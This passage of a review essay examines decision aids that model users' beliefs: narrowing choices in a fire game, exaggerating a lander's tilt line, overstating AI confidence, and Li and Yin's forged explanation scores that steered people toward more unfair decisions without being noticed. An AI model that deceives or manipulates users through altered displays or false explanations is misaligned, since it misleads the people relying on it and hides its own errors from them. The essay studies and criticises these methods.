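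Equal accuracy can hide such a difference. In an invented example, two operators each judge 100 leaks and 100 sensor faults. The first recognises 70 of the leaks and mistakes 10 faults for leaks, while the second recognises 90 leaks and mistakes 30 faults for leaks. Both are right 80% of the time and have the same sensitivity. Under the gold-standard utilities, an operator loses 80 points for a missed leak and 40 for a needless halt, so the first loses 2,800 points in total and the second 2,000.

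The operator with the lower threshold does better here, so "bias" may be too negative a word for the shift. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people without help were very reluctant to accept a theme, and the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is good depends on how much harm misses and false alarms each do, so a test of a display should record them separately.

### Narrowing the options

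A stronger intervention prevents the operator from taking some actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about fighting a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI scored the burning squares, and the software let the player choose only from those with scores close to the best. A setting controlled how close a score had to be, from 0, where the AI in effect chose alone, to 1, where the player could choose any burning square.

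At the best setting, around 0.1, people did about 30% better than people playing without help, on a measure based on how many squares caught fire. They also did 2.31% better than the AI alone, so they were adding something to its judgement. That margin is small, and probably slightly overstated because it comes from the best of many settings. But the method is attractive because it needs no model of anyone's beliefs. Designers can try different settings and keep the one that works best.

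The game had many possible actions, most of them poor. An operator who can only continue or halt has no bad options to remove, and removing either one leaves the decision to the software. Narrowing the choices also fails badly when the software has missed something, because the operator may see the right action but be unable to take it. An override would reduce that danger, but people could then ignore the software's advice and might lose some of the benefit.

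### Showing altered data

In the other two tasks in the study by Reddy and colleagues, software replaced true observations with artificial ones. In one, a driving game, the picture froze for a quarter of a second at regular intervals. Drivers could tell that the picture was late but steered as if it were current. The software predicted where the car was and generated a picture of the scene from there. Drivers stayed on the road significantly better with these pictures, and practice does not explain the gain, because half of them had the assisted condition first.

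The lunar lander task is more controversial. Players had to keep a descending spacecraft level, using a line on the screen that showed its tilt. The researchers suspected that people underestimate small tilts, so for each player they fitted a curve relating the tilt on the screen to the tilt the player seemed to perceive. The software then used the inverse of that curve to adjust the line. If a player seemed to perceive half the tilt, the line would show a 10-degree tilt as 20 degrees. Players kept the lander significantly more level with the exaggerated line.

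Every player flew ten landings without help before flying with it, because the software had to learn the curve first, so practice might explain the improvement. Reddy and colleagues replied that performance was fairly constant over the unassisted landings and improved sharply when the assistance began, which makes practice an unlikely explanation for most of the gain. It is less clear that the software corrected a false belief. An exaggerated line also makes small tilts easier to see, which could help even someone who doesn't tend to underestimate them. Showing every player a line that always doubled the tilt would have been a useful comparison.

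A display can also overstate the software's confidence in its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer questions, see advice with a confidence level, and then revise their answers. They fitted a model of when people changed their minds and by how much, and used it to find the displayed confidence that should lead to the best final answers. The resulting formula usually overstated the confidence of the advice, but never changed which answer the advice favoured.

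In experiments with 50 Americans on each of four tasks and 50 British participants on each of two, overstating the advice improved final accuracy by a statistically significant amount overall. The gain in Britain was 5.2 percentage points. The "AI" advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, and it was usually more accurate than the people it advised. Exaggeration should help most when this is true, because following the advice more often is then usually right, but it also makes wrong advice more persuasive.

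### When does a correction become a deception?

The exaggerated line gives the lander's pilot a more accurate belief about the spacecraft but a false belief about the instrument. It can be defended on the grounds that no display is a neutral copy of the world, and that the accurate line seemed to mislead people. But a pilot who reads the angle aloud to a colleague will pass on a false number, and one who compares it with another instrument will think that something has broken. Vodrahalli and colleagues agreed that their method can mislead users and said that it was not suitable for practical use.

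Telling operators about a distortion removes most of the objection. Reddy and colleagues mention the warning on car mirrors that objects may be closer than they appear, which lets drivers allow for the distortion. A line labelled "tilt × 2" would be honest in the same way. It might work less well if pilots mentally halved what they saw, but they would still find small tilts easier to notice. Overstated confidence is harder to disclose without losing its effect, because people who know that "90% sure" means 75% have every reason to read it as 75%. A good test of whether an aid depends on deception therefore seems to be whether it still works once the operator knows about the distortion.

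A display can fail this test without showing anything false. The trainee who sees only the trend plot would probably object on learning that the software had hidden a low pressure reading to produce the right belief. Horvitz and Barry suggest an easy way to call up everything else, which would answer part of that objection by letting the trainee check. But checking would bring back the error that the software was meant to prevent.

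The method can also be used to make people's decisions worse. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained models to predict how people respond to an AI's recommendation and the importance scores that explain it. They then searched for scores that would push people towards a chosen decision. The search began from random numbers and had no access to the AI, so the final scores did not describe the AI's reasoning. The scores only had to support the AI's recommendation.

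When the chosen decisions were the most accurate available, the altered scores significantly improved people's accuracy in three of four tasks. In another experiment, Li and Yin chose decisions that favoured some groups over others, such as rating men as high earners and women as low earners. People's decisions became significantly more unfair on at least one measure in three of the tasks. In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations as no less useful, transparent or trustworthy than the originals. Nobody asked them to identify the altered explanations, and they might have done better if warned. But an operator's satisfaction with a display is clearly poor evidence that the display is not misleading.

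### If the model is wrong, or the operator changes

If the model of the pilot is wrong, a correction can make the pilot's error larger. Suppose the software doubles the displayed tilt because its model predicts that a pilot perceives half of it, but this pilot actually perceives 80%. The pilot would read a 10-degree tilt as 8 degrees from the true line and as 16 from the doubled one, so doubling increases the error from 2 degrees to 6. Doubling does harm whenever the pilot perceives more than two thirds of the tilt. Milder interventions do less harm when the model is wrong. Highlighting the wrong gauge, for example, wastes a moment but leaves every reading true.

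Reddy and colleagues' answer is to learn the model from each user and keep improving it. In their simulations, the help improved with more data. However, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that some biases cannot be detected by observation alone, because a biased user in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased user in another, however long the software observes them. This matters less where the software knows the environment well. The paper also proves that, for biases that depend on what a person already believes, such as favouring confirming evidence, an observer can tell biased and unbiased users apart after a period in which no action earns a reward. Trainers could arrange such a period in a simulator, but not during a real burn.

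Operators also change in response to the display. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that they do not, and named this as a limitation. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who saw recommendations lowered their thresholds further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. A pilot might likewise learn to read the exaggerated line correctly as an instrument, and software that kept doubling the tilt would then cause overcorrection. Reddy and colleagues reported that adaptation tended to improve performance in practice, but their pilots flew only ten short assisted landings. Months of use could have a different effect, and a pilot who had grown used to the exaggerated line might underreact on a spacecraft without it. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) cites assistive state estimation, which assumes the person does not change, but treats a person's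 learning as something to model and influence.

### Who chooses the target belief?

Assistive state estimation aims to make the user's beliefs match the software's estimate of the state. Reddy and colleagues argue that the software only has to be more accurate than the user. That standard is reasonable for average performance but worse for rare failures, because an operator is there partly to notice when the software is wrong.

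During the 1985 Challenger launch, Jenny Howard had the crew disable the automatic engine shutdown. A display designed to bring her belief into line with the automatic system's assessment would have emphasised the rising temperature readings and left out whatever supported her doubts. By working as intended, it would have made the system's error harder to catch.

One reply is to aim for good outcomes instead of a particular belief, as EVDI does. Someone then has to supply the utilities, but people can inspect and argue about them, as they could with the values that Vista's designers collected from flight controllers. EVDI still relies on the gold-standard model's probabilities, so it does not protect against a mistake in that model.

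Another reply is to leave the conclusion to the operator. The Navy display listed the assumptions behind its assessment and the evidence against it, and officers rated that panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. Benk and Miller's participants who explored the evidence without a recommendation were as accurate as the others and kept their usual threshold. However, they took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who simply saw a recommendation. The extra 20 seconds may be acceptable for a radiologist but not for a flight controller during a burn.
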